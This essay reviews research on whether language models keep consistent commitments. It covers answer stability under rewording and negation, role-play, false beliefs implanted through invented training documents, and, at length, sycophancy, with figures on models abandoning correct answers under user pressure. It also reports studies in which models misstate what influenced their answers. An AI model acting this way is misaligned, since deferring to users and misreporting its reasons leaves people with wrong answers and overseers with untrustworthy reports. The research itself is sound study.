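In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four standard tests. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling couldn't change their answers. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword the questions, and two automatic checks to discard versions that changed the meaning. Human readers of about 1,250 pairs agreed 92 to 98 per cent of the time that the two questions meant the same thing. GPT-4.1, the strongest model on the factual tests, had the following results.

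| Test | Right in the original wording | Right on average across wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 20.99% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.05% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.69% |

Rewording questions changes the results for individual questions a good deal, but average accuracy hardly changes because gains and losses cancel out. In the most striking case, Faghih and colleagues scored a small model, Qwen 3 1.7B, on TruthfulQA both by its answers to the original questions and by its most common result across wordings. Its accuracy was the same either way, but the two results differed on 23 per cent of the questions.

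GPT-4.1's figures look better when compared with what chance would produce. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each wording of a GSM8K question right, independently of the others, a set of just two wordings would contain a conflict 18 per cent of the time, and larger sets would contain one more often. The observed rate is 15 per cent, so the model's mistakes must cluster on certain questions, while its answers to most of the others are stable.

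The last column only approximates a count of contradictions, because graders on the factual tests marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It misses the contradiction when a model names two different wrong cities, since both answers are marked incorrect. It also counts answers as conflicting when a model names a wrong city and then declines to answer, although the model has made only one claim.

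Faghih and colleagues also found that models often failed a question in its original wording but got it right in at least one other, in some cases on an extra 30 per cent of questions. They take this to mean that the models had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it. They may be right, but more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 models came out in spring 2025, so newer models may well do better.

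Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added an irrelevant sentence before a question without changing the question itself. For example, they told a model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and scored how similar the two sets were. This accounts for random variation between answers, but the score measures only whether the added context makes a difference. A model that answered "white" 80 per cent of the time and "red" 20 per cent of the time in both conditions would get a perfect score, even though it hadn't settled on one answer.

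Across 16 models, answers that were stable in this way were more likely to be correct. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stability score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 92 per cent of the time on simple arithmetic problems, 82 per cent on SimpleQA, and only 60 per cent on high-school statistics. Chance would be 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models were both stable and wrong, as if they shared a misconception.

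A consistent model has to change its answer when a question is negated. If it names Canberra as the capital of Australia, it should name somewhere else when asked for a city that is not the capital. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on such pairs of questions. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it changed its answer to the negated one in only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Its new answers were nearly always of the right kind, so it hadn't lost track of the subject. A model that answers "Canberra" both times has given incompatible answers, but a test that only counted matching words would score it as consistent.

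Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same weakness in attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. One research team had trained a probe that could tell true from false sentences with over 80 per cent accuracy, but none of the team's sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which shows that the probe had not found a general representation of truth in the model.

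### Earlier and later turns

A model may give a stable answer to a factual question without keeping a record of it, by working out the answer afresh each time. A more revealing test is to introduce something new in a conversation and see whether the model keeps track of it. *StateWise* (2026) did this with instructions, such as a rule about how to format replies, some of which the user later withdrew. In 240 conversations, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, obeyed 89 per cent of the rules in force at the first turn but only 65 per cent of those in force at the eighth. On 11 per cent of the turns after a change, it also followed a withdrawn rule that it was unlikely to satisfy by chance.

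The researchers then asked the model to write down which rules were in force before each reply, which amounts to giving it Ann's notebook. This lowered the share of rules it kept by 21 percentage points. Its list matched the true one 0.3 per cent of the time. It left rules out, invented others from the task at hand and, unlike Ann, never listed any as withdrawn. However, the rules were instructions rather than claims, and a larger model might keep a better list.

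Stronger models can acknowledge a correction without acting on it, as Muhammad thought Claude did in the exchange about AI companions. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) counted how often two Google models do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it changed what it did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. The gap was clearest in programming tasks, where the model has already built its early assumptions into the code. So models don't generally acknowledge corrections without acting on them, but they may fail to change everything that depends on the old claim.

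Models can also miss contradictions in text they are given. *VISTA* (2025) tested whether models could detect when another model contradicted something it had written earlier in a conversation. The score combines how many contradictions a model finds with how many of its reported contradictions are real. Every model scored higher when the prompt included the full conversation. The gain was 61 points for GPT-5 but only 9 for the older GPT-4o.

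An outside program can do some of this bookkeeping. The system in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) translates each answer into logical notation and adds it to a store of commitments. A separate program, called a solver, then checks whether everything in the store can be true together. If it can't, the system identifies the answers that conflict and tries to repair them. Ann relies on paper too, so outside storage alone is no objection. But the part of Ann's work that mattered was noticing the contradiction, and here the solver detects it. If anything in this set-up keeps track of commitments, it is the whole system and not the network.

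Larger shifts appear when the conversation contains arguments. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests, had them discuss the matter with another model, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated views and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 per cent. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its survey answers after reading long political texts. These changes aren't all random, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its survey answers after doing its own research on the web.

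The questions behind these figures were about what to do or what to favour, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind about that, so the figures don't show that models fail to keep track of facts. A more awkward finding is that the models' stated views and actions shifted by different amounts. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a view. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's choices changed in 40 per cent of cases, well above the rate for its stated views. Someone who accepts a new claim should also accept what follows from it, but these models seem to do the two partly independently.

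### Suppositions, stories and assigned characters

When Ann supposes that the lamp is red, she reasons from the supposition without believing it, and she can drop it at will. A model that handles suppositions well should likewise change its answers while it is supposing something and return to its earlier answers when it stops.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the most convincing instructions they could devise in support of a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The model then relied on the claim in related tasks, such as writing a program for a smart oven. When the researchers told it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim, it often went back to the truth. Slocum and colleagues count this as a failure to implant a belief, though it is what one would hope for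 if the model were only supposing the claim.

It is harder to tell whether a model still represents the truth when the context calls for false answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined the internal representations of Gemma 3, a Google model. They gave it questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with both answers filled in, and trained a probe on its representations to tell the true answers from the false ones. When they then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe's scores flipped, and it rated false answers as true. The probe had apparently learned to detect whichever answer the context called for.

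They trained a second probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that its scores had to match the facts in both. Then they fed the model finished conversations, including one in which an AI talks about its own consciousness and another in which it comes to describe itself as a god. The scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the scores for questions about the topic of the conversation flipped again. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction affected the scores much less.

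This suggests that Gemma 3 separates a story from the facts better than it separates a role from them. But even when the scores flipped, the model may still have represented the true answer in a form the probe couldn't detect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a conversation cues the model to play a particular role. If so, a probe may detect what is true according to the character.

Assigned characters therefore raise two questions about consistency. The first is whether the character's claims are consistent with each other. In *PICon* (2026), an interviewer questions a model that is playing a person, and an evaluator looks for conflicts between its answers. The evaluator marks a conflict if the person is 30 at one point and 40 at another, but must read the answers as consistent whenever that is possible. The second question is whether the model's own claims stay the same despite the role-play.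 A model playing a flat-earther should call the Earth flat, and that answer is no evidence of what it would otherwise claim. To find that out, an experimenter would have to ask about the Earth before, during and after the role-play, and ask the model to answer some questions outside the role. To pass, the model would need something like Brandom's two sets of books, one for the character's claims and one for its own.

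### Answering a question and judging the answer

Someone who claims that Canberra is the capital of Australia should also accept that claim when another person makes it. Researchers test language models for this kind of consistency by using one model both as a generator, which answers questions, and as a validator, which judges whether a given answer is right. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats the validator's verdict as the model's current "belief". It defines a generator as consistent if it gives some probability to every answer the validator accepts and none to any other. The generator's probability for an answer need not match the validator's confidence in it. For example, if the request is to name a red thing, the validator may accept "blood" with high confidence while the generator rarely produces it, because there are many other good answers.

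*RankAlign* (2025) compared the two roles across whole lists of candidate answers. In open models, the generator's preferences and the validator's confidence were only weakly correlated, on tasks ranging from question answering to judging whether two words are synonyms. Further training narrowed the gap by 31.8 per cent on average. A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model contradicts itself, since people also recognise names they can't recall. *UQ* (2025) found that the gap between accuracy at answering and accuracy at judging widened as models became more capable, but the models were judging other models' answers, so the result doesn't show whether a model agrees with itself.

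A judge can also assess reasons. In one test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), the generator must write a correct answer with a correct explanation, and the evaluator then judges whether both are correct. This comes closer to asking both of Brandom's questions about an assertion.

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false.

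### Tracking commitments or repeating the training data

A model might give stable answers because it keeps track of its commitments, or because its training text favours the same answer in every context. For example, so many documents call Canberra the capital of Australia that a model will answer "Canberra" to almost any wording of the question.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, discusses a reason to hope that models can do more than repeat their training data. True statements don't contradict one another, and many support one another, so a model might use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors in the data. Queloz mainly argues that there is less reason to hope for this in normative domains such as ethics, because people hold several values that conflict and have no common measure. If so, we should expect even a very good model to give less stable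 answers to moral questions than to questions about capital cities, which is what the experiments suggest.

To implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, Slocum and colleagues trained it on 40,000 invented documents about each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In most cases, the model then applied the claim to related tasks, such as roughly estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. It also defended the claim through four turns of debate. In another model, Qwen 3 32B, extra thinking before answering made almost no difference. So a model can pass many tests of consistency on a false claim that it holds only because researchers wrote documents asserting it.

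The model may have done more than repeat the documents, since working from an oven's temperature to a maintenance budget looks like drawing out the consequences of a claim. But the researchers had based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, so some of the reasoning may have been in the training text. The gravity case looks more like repetition, because the model uses the new law in a physics problem and the old one when asked for criticism, and nothing makes it reconcile them. Yet Qwen 3 sometimes treated the two baking temperatures as competing claims. It mentioned both in its reasoning, noted that 350 °F was the usual advice, and settled on 450 °F, the wrong answer.

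Ordinary truth probes, which read a model's internal states, don't show which claims the model will maintain when challenged. They classified most of the implanted claims as true, but they did the same for claims that the model had only received in its instructions and tended to abandon. The researchers then trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to search for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. It found one in most cases, though not for the most plausible claims. The probe relied partly on a feature linked to hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model represented the false claims as suppositions. But the invented documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have picked up on that.

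### What the philosophical positions predict

Neither Davidson's nor Brandom's view implies a particular score on these tests. Brandom's parrot could be perfectly consistent without claiming anything, and people still make claims when they contradict themselves. Brandom cares whether a speaker repairs incompatible commitments, so the withdrawn rules and the two laws of gravity would matter more to him than average agreement.

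Briscoe's detective story depends on the ability to mark one's own earlier claim as withdrawn, so a model's failure to do this is more informative on his position. Llama 3.1 8B seems to lack this ability, at least where instructions are concerned. That isn't evidence against Briscoe, who never claimed that every fluent system has it. Deciding between him and Brandom would require a system that learned to correct its own record without any human conversation in its training, and none of these models meets that condition.

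Burge's work suggests comparing stable answers to colour constancy. A visual system can represent one colour through many changes of light, and a language model often gives one answer through many changes of wording. Burge would ask whether we need to mention what the model represents to explain what it does. There is some case that we do in the cake example, because the single content "cakes bake at 450 °F" explains the model's oven program, its maintenance estimate and its persistence in debate, and that content is wrong because of how cakes bake. But Burge's argument concerns perception, which puts an animal in touch with the particular things around it, and a model that takes in only text has never perceived an oven. Anyone extending the argument has to explain how documents could put a model in touch with things, as light from the cloth does for Ann.

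## Whether language models keep a claim apart from who is asking

Canberra is the capital of Australia whether or not Ben thinks so. Suppose a chatbot gives him that answer however he words the question, but switches to Sydney once he says, "I think it's Sydney." The chatbot has failed to keep the claim apart from the person asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants without new evidence.

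In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In the kind of human rankings that developers use in post-training, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models, which developers train to predict what people will prefer, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

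Sycophancy became a public issue because of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings (The Decoder, 2025). The episode shows that ratings can push a model towards pleasing people. But it mostly concerned tone and emotional support, so it gives little evidence of how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct answer.

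### How far a denial should move a model

A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees isn't always being sycophantic, because the disagreement can itself be evidence. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of a yes-or-no claim, and is right about 90 per cent of such claims. A user denies the claim. Users like this one are right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. In 100 such cases, we should expect the model to be right in about 86, so the denial should lower its confidence slightly.

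| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User agrees with the model | 54 | 4 |
| User denies what the model says | 36 | 6 |

The user denies the claim in 42 cases, and the model is right in 36 of them. So after a denial the model should be about 86 per cent sure:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a user who judges independently is right 60 per cent of the time. If the model gave way whenever the user disagreed, it would lose 36 right answers to correct 6 wrong ones. It should switch only for a user who is right more than 90 per cent of the time. But if a model is only 55 per cent sure of an answer, the same user's denial should lower its confidence to about 45 per cent, and it could reasonably switch.

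The calculation also shows why repetition shouldn't matter much. Each independent denial multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by two thirds, so the first takes them from 9 to 1 down to 6 to 1. It would take six such denials, from people with separate sources of error, to bring the model's confidence below 50 per cent, and one person repeating a denial six times counts only once. "Are you sure?" is evidence against an answer only if users ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

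*BASIL* (2025) applies the same rule, Bayes' rule, to language models. It measures a model's probabilities and compares their actual changes with those the rule requires. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that *BASIL* concluded rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy.

### How often models change their answers

In early experiments, language models changed their answers very often when questioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which the bare question "Are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The rate depends heavily on the model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested each model only on questions it answered correctly even when the options were reordered. Among three small open models, pushback without any content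 overturned 38.6 per cent of these answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7 per cent in Mistral 7B and 0.8 per cent in Gemma 2 9B.

Models also adapt to what users say about themselves. Yang and colleagues used prompts in which a user describes her background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question in philosophy, politics or language research. The finished versions of three small open models agreed with the user 92 to 94 per cent of the time. If users were evenly divided between the two positions, a model with a fixed view would agree with about half of them.

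*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most careful measurements of current commercial models. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged whether what the narrator of a short story did was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed the exchange with one added line from the user and asked for the verdict again. In a matched control, they left out only that line, so they could subtract the verdict changes that would have happened without it.

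In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and in others the user mildly challenged the verdict without offering an opinion. The table shows the increase in changed verdicts over the control, in percentage points.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
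| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how far one kind of line moved a model barely predicted how far the other kind would, so a single sycophancy score leaves out a lot. Polite challenges had more effect than insults, and Claude Opus 5 hardly moved at all.

The models changed their verdicts far more often on stories where their own answers had varied when they were asked repeatedly. As the 55 per cent case shows, some of this could be reasonable if a user's moral opinion counts as evidence. The changes are harder to defend on stories where a model had given the same verdict all 21 times. On those, the confident opinion still raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of change by 17.5 points. In one, a narrator cleans an open wound by pouring water on it. Sonnet 5 had called this acceptable every time, but called it wrong after a user said it was.

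### From right to wrong and from wrong to right

Unlike these stories, which have no agreed answers, benchmarks with known answers can show whether a change was for the better. *PARROT* (2025) summarises one of them, SycEval, which challenged models on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

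A model that always gave way could also produce this pattern if it began with enough wrong answers. We need to know what share of its right answers a model gives up, and what share of its wrong ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) scores the two separately for this reason. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of SycEval on their three small models, the finished versions gave up 43, 46 and 68 per cent of their right answers. Some of the objections included arguments, though, as they escalated from a simple contradiction to a justification and then a citation.

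Huang and Zhang also gave six of their models an arithmetic task, in which they had to follow a short program through many rounds and say on which side of a threshold a number ended up. Under the confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points. Under the mild challenge, the difference was 65 points. It did this by redoing the calculation. Without any pushback, 15 per cent of its second replies showed working. Most of the polite objections raised that to between 70 and 91 per cent, and the great majority of the replies with working reached the correct answer.

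When given the confident opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. It switched answers in 98 per cent of the replies that contained no working. In one exchange, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, then gave a new, incorrect number without showing any calculation.

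Given the same line from the user, Sonnet 4.6 took it as a reason to check, as Ann does when she takes the swatch to the window after Ben's remark, while Haiku 4.5 took it as the answer. GPT-5 mini, the model that the confident opinion had swayed most on the moral stories, barely changed its answers on arithmetic, so a model can defer to users on one subject but not another.

### Professors, strangers and insistent users

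If a professor of geography says Australia's capital is Sydney, a model should take that more seriously than the same claim from a stranger. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They put one sentence before a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B", and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities towards B. They tested 13 versions of five small open models, taken from different stages of training.

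A professor's claim influenced the models more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". This held even for models that had only been pretrained, so they presumably learned this from ordinary text. But the user's insistence influenced them more than the professor's claim did, which is hard to justify if nobody has said the user knows the subject.

The results for the unreliable stranger are even harder to reconcile with the idea that models weigh evidence. A person guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The stranger is wrong almost every time, so when he says "B", B should become less likely. None of the sentences made B less likely in any model. Mentioning an option without claiming that it was right had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so much of the shift seems to come from the letter B appearing in the prompt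 rather than from anybody's authority.

Yao and colleagues also compared the effect of a user's suggestion before and after the model had answered. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, it changed between 12 and 52 per cent of post-trained models' correct answers, but seldom those a model strongly preferred. When the user sent the same sentence as a reply to the model's answer, it changed between 61 and 100 per cent. Several models then changed the answers they had most strongly preferred about as often as their other answers. The exception was Qwen 2.5, which changed nearly all the answers it had preferred most weakly but only about a quarter of those it had preferred most strongly.

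A user's disagreement after seeing the model's answer may be slightly better evidence than an opinion given beforehand. That could justify a small difference in how the model responds, but not giving up nearly every firmly held answer. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, which seems right. Their models were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may do better.

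### What the user believes and what is so

Brandom's scorekeeper can attribute a claim to someone without acknowledging it herself. A sycophantic model fails to do this when it accepts a claim that it should only attribute to the user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that can reveal the opposite failure, in which a model doesn't attribute a claim to the user because the model itself rejects it. A user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, and then asks, "Do I believe that?", repeating the claim. The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. Other questions ask whether the claim is true, or what a third person such as Mary believes.

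The 2025 version of Suzgun and colleagues' study tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer models, GPT-4o and those released after it, told true claims from false ones about 91 per cent of the time. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and often corrected the user instead. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that they were right about 95 per cent of false beliefs attributed to a third person, but only 62.6 per cent of those stated in the first person.

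The result for Mary shows that these models can report a belief that they would reject, which is a large part of what attributing a belief requires. But they have trouble when the belief belongs to the person they are talking to. Moran's point about self-knowledge suggests one explanation. A person would normally answer the question "Do I believe that the capital is Sydney?" by thinking about Australia, and a model that does the same when a user asks has answered as if the question were about its own belief. Post-training may also have taught the models to correct users' mistakes, which is usually what users want.

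Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, support an explanation of this kind. They gave the test to ten open models, the newest from the Qwen 3.5 family, and replaced "believe" with other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims, meaning the models more readily accepted that a user doubted a claim when the claim was false.

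The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43 per cent of the reasoning Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model was mainly checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these replies were right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over four verbs, including "believe" and "think". Telling them to check lowered it to 37 per cent.

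So the models have most of the ability they need, but they often answer the wrong question. Nguyen and Salim also found a way to separate the two questions inside one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, by reducing the influence of the words stating the claim while the model produced its answer. The model then acknowledged 71 per cent of users' false beliefs, up from 59 per cent, and got only slightly worse at judging whether the same claims were true. The method did little for the other nine models. They did not test commercial frontier models, which may do better.

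For a Brandomian, sycophancy is probably the more serious of the two failures. When a model adopts Ben's view that the capital of Australia is Sydney, his attitude determines what it claims about the world. A model that wrongly tells Ben he doesn't believe this has made a mistake about him, but its own claim about Australia is unchanged.

### Learned agreement or a missing record

Sycophancy might arise because people's feedback teaches models to agree with users instead of assessing what they say. Or it might arise because a model has no stable record of what it has claimed and why, so the latest message influences its answer most. The difference matters to Briscoe's view because a model without such a record could not keep track of its own commitments. A model that has learned to please users still could, as a tactful person can say "You may be right" without meaning it.

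The rankings that Sharma and colleagues studied and the ratings behind the GPT-4o update both support the first explanation, but rankings can't explain all of the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three models at every stage of training, using three tests. After training on example responses, but before training on rankings, the models' scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after the rankings. Training on rankings raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In SmolLM3, the share of right answers given up under pressure fell at every stage, from 66 per cent after pretraining to 43 per cent at the end.

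This means the rankings aren't responsible for most of the sycophancy, at least in these models. Developers may still be responsible, because they also choose the example responses, and a model can learn to agree with users from examples as well as from ratings. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. For all three models, the four highest-scoring collections consisted of example responses. The researchers don't claim that this correlation proves the cause.

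Yao and colleagues also found that models fresh from pretraining mostly kept their answers when a user said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version that had been through some post-training abandoned more of its answers. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of their right answers, but the users in that study offered arguments and citations, and a network that has only learned to continue text may well continue a confident correction by accepting it.

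The missing-record explanation also fits poorly with how firmly the models held their answers. In the same experiments, post-training increased the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over its nearest rival by a factor of two to twenty, measured on a logarithmic scale. So the models that gave way most easily in conversation had the more settled answers. Huang and Zhang also found that a model asked again without any objection kept its earlier answer more often than it would have chosen that answer afresh. The earlier answer therefore has some influence on the model, but not enough to withstand a user's disagreement.

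Many models seem unable to say reliably why they changed their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) looked at cases in which a user's suggestion had demonstrably influenced the answer. Nine of eleven frontier models attributed their answer to the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of these cases. After training to acknowledge such influences in its reasoning, a model could distinguish fairly well there between suggestions that had affected its answer and those that hadn't, but its final answers did so no better than chance. This is like Ann writing "It looks white in daylight" in her notebook's column for reasons when her real reason was that Ben had said so. People also misjudge what influenced them, but a record that leaves out other people's influence is little help in keeping their claims apart from one's own.

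Huang and Zhang tested whether a missing record of reasons was the main cause by writing reasons into the model's earlier turn. On the moral stories, a full rationale reduced the effect of the user's opinion by only 3 points on average compared with a bare verdict, and filler text of the same length produced much of the same reduction. On arithmetic, a complete and correct derivation helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more. Pressure raised its rate of abandoning the right answer by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the earlier turn gave only the number and the verdict. But the benefit was uncertain when the researchers repeated the test on new problems, and a flawed derivation could also make the model keep a wrong answer under pressure.

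Developers have several ways to reduce sycophancy by further training. Yang and colleagues mention fine-tuning on artificial examples and adjusting only selected parts of the network, and Yao and colleagues mention subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. None of these methods gives the model a record. If they work, even when users object in new ways, that supports the view that models have learned to agree and can learn not to. Differences between existing models also support this view. Yao and colleagues wanted a model to keep a firm answer under a bare objection, to trust credible sources more than discredited ones, and to yield less when it was more confident. No model they tested did all three, but at least one model did each, so nothing about language models in general seems to prevent it.

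Training against sycophancy can also go too far. Ma and colleagues, cited by Huang and Zhang, argue that suppressing it can impair rational updating. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on any test that only counts how often a model abandons a right answer. But it would be as insensitive to evidence as a model that always gives way, because neither model's response would depend on whether the user was right.

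## Whether arguing with others corrects errors that thinking alone does not

On the epistemic reading of the claim that objectivity requires other people, exchanging reasons with others corrects errors that one person would keep making however long she thought alone. Ben's remark about the lamp helped Ann because it gave her a reason she could check. A language model that gives way to every objection does not benefit from hearing them. A fair test would compare people who reason together with one person who makes the same extra effort alone.

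Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, hold that humans evolved the ability to reason in order to argue. People depend heavily on what they hear from others, who can mislead them, so they benefit from being good at producing persuasive arguments and evaluating other people's. On this theory, someone reasoning alone mostly looks for support for what she already thinks, and she needs someone who disagrees to look for the flaws. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that even if reasoning evolved for argument, humans came to use it for reflection and for deciding what to do. If so, we can't infer from its origin how well people reason alone.

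### Groups and the four-card problem

Psychologists often use the Wason selection task to study whether arguing with others corrects errors. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it.

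*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) summarises the main comparisons. In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, about 9 per cent of people working alone solved the problem, compared with 70 per cent in discussion groups. In two later studies, the figures were 9 and 50 per cent, and 20 and 63 per cent.

A group might succeed only because one member already knew the answer. If 9 per cent of people can solve the problem alone, 43 per cent of six-person groups will contain at least one of them (1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43). Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that, which supports Sperber and Mercier's claim in *Reasoning as a social competence* that groups sometimes do better than any of their members. The 63 per cent result is less impressive, because when 20 per cent of people can solve the problem alone, two thirds of five-person groups will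 contain a solver, who only has to convince the others.

Still, a vote would usually have gone against the solver, so convincing the others suggests that members respond to the argument about the 7 and not just to how many people hold each view. Massolo and colleagues cite a study of another logic problem in which Trouche and colleagues found that the exchange of arguments explained the groups' success better than the members' confidence did.

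People can also learn the answer without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. The researchers credit the pooling of information and the feedback people got from their winnings and losses. A person working alone could also get feedback from winning or losing money.

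Groups can also share a mistake. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether conclusions followed from premises, either alone or in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. In one argument, the premises were that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman who doesn't act. On valid arguments, groups were right 81 per cent of the time and individuals 68 per cent. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like this one, groups did worse than individuals, averaging 0.99 correct answers out of two against 1.22 (p = .014). The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the analysis counted all 120 group members separately even though each group gave one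 answer. But a second study, in which the same 115 students worked alone and then in groups, also found no improvement on invalid arguments.

A plausible explanation is that people don't look for flaws in an argument when they all believe its conclusion. The students, like the people under the red lamp, shared a source of error, so adding another student would do little to correct it. Moshman also notes that groups can be less rational than their members, and thinks groups do best when their members respect both reasons and one another.

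### Two guesses from one head

Other people can help correct errors even when they give no reasons. Suppose a curtain is 100 inches long, and Ann guesses 110 while Ben guesses 120. Their average, 115, is off by 15 inches, which is no better on average than picking one of their guesses at random. But if Ben guesses 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. Averaging helps when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which happens more often when their errors are less correlated.

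If two unbiased estimates have the same variance and their errors have correlation *r*, their average has (1 + *r*)/2 times the variance of either estimate. Averaging more such estimates brings this ratio down towards *r*.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left after averaging two estimates | Variance left after averaging an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
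| 0.2 | 60% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |

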